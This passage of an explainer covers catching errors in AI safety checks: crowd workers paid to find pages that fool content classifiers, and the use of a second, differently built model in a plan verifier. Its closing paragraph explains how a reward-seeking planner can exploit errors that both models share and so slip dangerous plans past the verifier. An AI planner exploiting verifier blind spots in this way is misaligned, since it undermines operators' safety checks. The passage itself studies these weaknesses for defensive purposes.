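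Attenberg and colleagues instead paid online workers to submit pages that would fool the classifier. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. The bonus was highest when the classifier was confident in its mistake. Trusted human judges decided what each page contained.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the stratified sample | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
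|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. That amounts to about one such mistake for every 15 pages submitted.

Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on some of the workers' examples, and it correctly classified the others, so the errors had a common pattern. But this model did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on the stratified sample did poorly on the workers' examples. The two methods had found different weaknesses, so neither can replace the other.

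The payment scheme needed several revisions. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged as offensive, because these were easier to find. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues then set up separate tasks for the two kinds of error. A company could likewise pay testers separately for dangerous plans that its verifier passes and safe plans that it rejects.

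Later projects also used people's curiosity to find model errors. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers a simple rule that approximates how a model makes its confident predictions, and challenges them to come up with an example that contradicts it. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest that rewarded participants for finding images that leading classifiers got wrong.

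This method assumes that people can think of cases the model gets wrong and that someone can judge the truth quickly and safely. Reading a web page takes a minute and is safe, but checking a driving plan may require driving it. Some errors in a world model are still easy to spot without a real trial. Anyone watching a simulated video of the jumping car in Seo and colleagues' experiment could recognise that the jump is impossible. A viewer would be much less likely to notice that a video leaves out a patch of ice.

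### A second model from a different class

Another option is to compare the world model with one built on different assumptions. Adding more networks of the same kind may not help, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as they did in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. A physics model that includes friction, or a model trained on accident reports, might make different predictions there.

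The verifier can require a plan to be safe under every model in either confidence set. The two-line proof then works if the true model is in at least one of the sets, which is a weaker assumption than before. But the verifier will also reject more safe plans. If it would reject 5% of safe plans using either set alone, it could reject up to 10% using both.

The benefit of a second model depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each model misses 1% of dangers. If the misses are independent, 0.01% of dangers get past both. If the second model misses half of the dangers that the first one misses, 0.5% get past both, which is 50 times as many. Two teams that use different software but the same accident records could easily have this problem.

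Comparing the two models can show which rejected plans would be most useful to test. If the first model estimates route 3's hazard at 3% and the second estimates it at 0.05%, the company has a reason to investigate a route that its original model would never have recommended. The company can find this disagreement by building and running the second model, without making any trips, but it needs real-world evidence to decide which model is right.

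A planner can also exploit errors that two models share. When it searches for the most rewarding plan that both models permit, it rejects plans whose dangers only one model misses. Both models wrongly rate any remaining dangerous plan as safe, so their agreement on it adds no assurance. The operator therefore still needs real tests of the plan the planner chooses.
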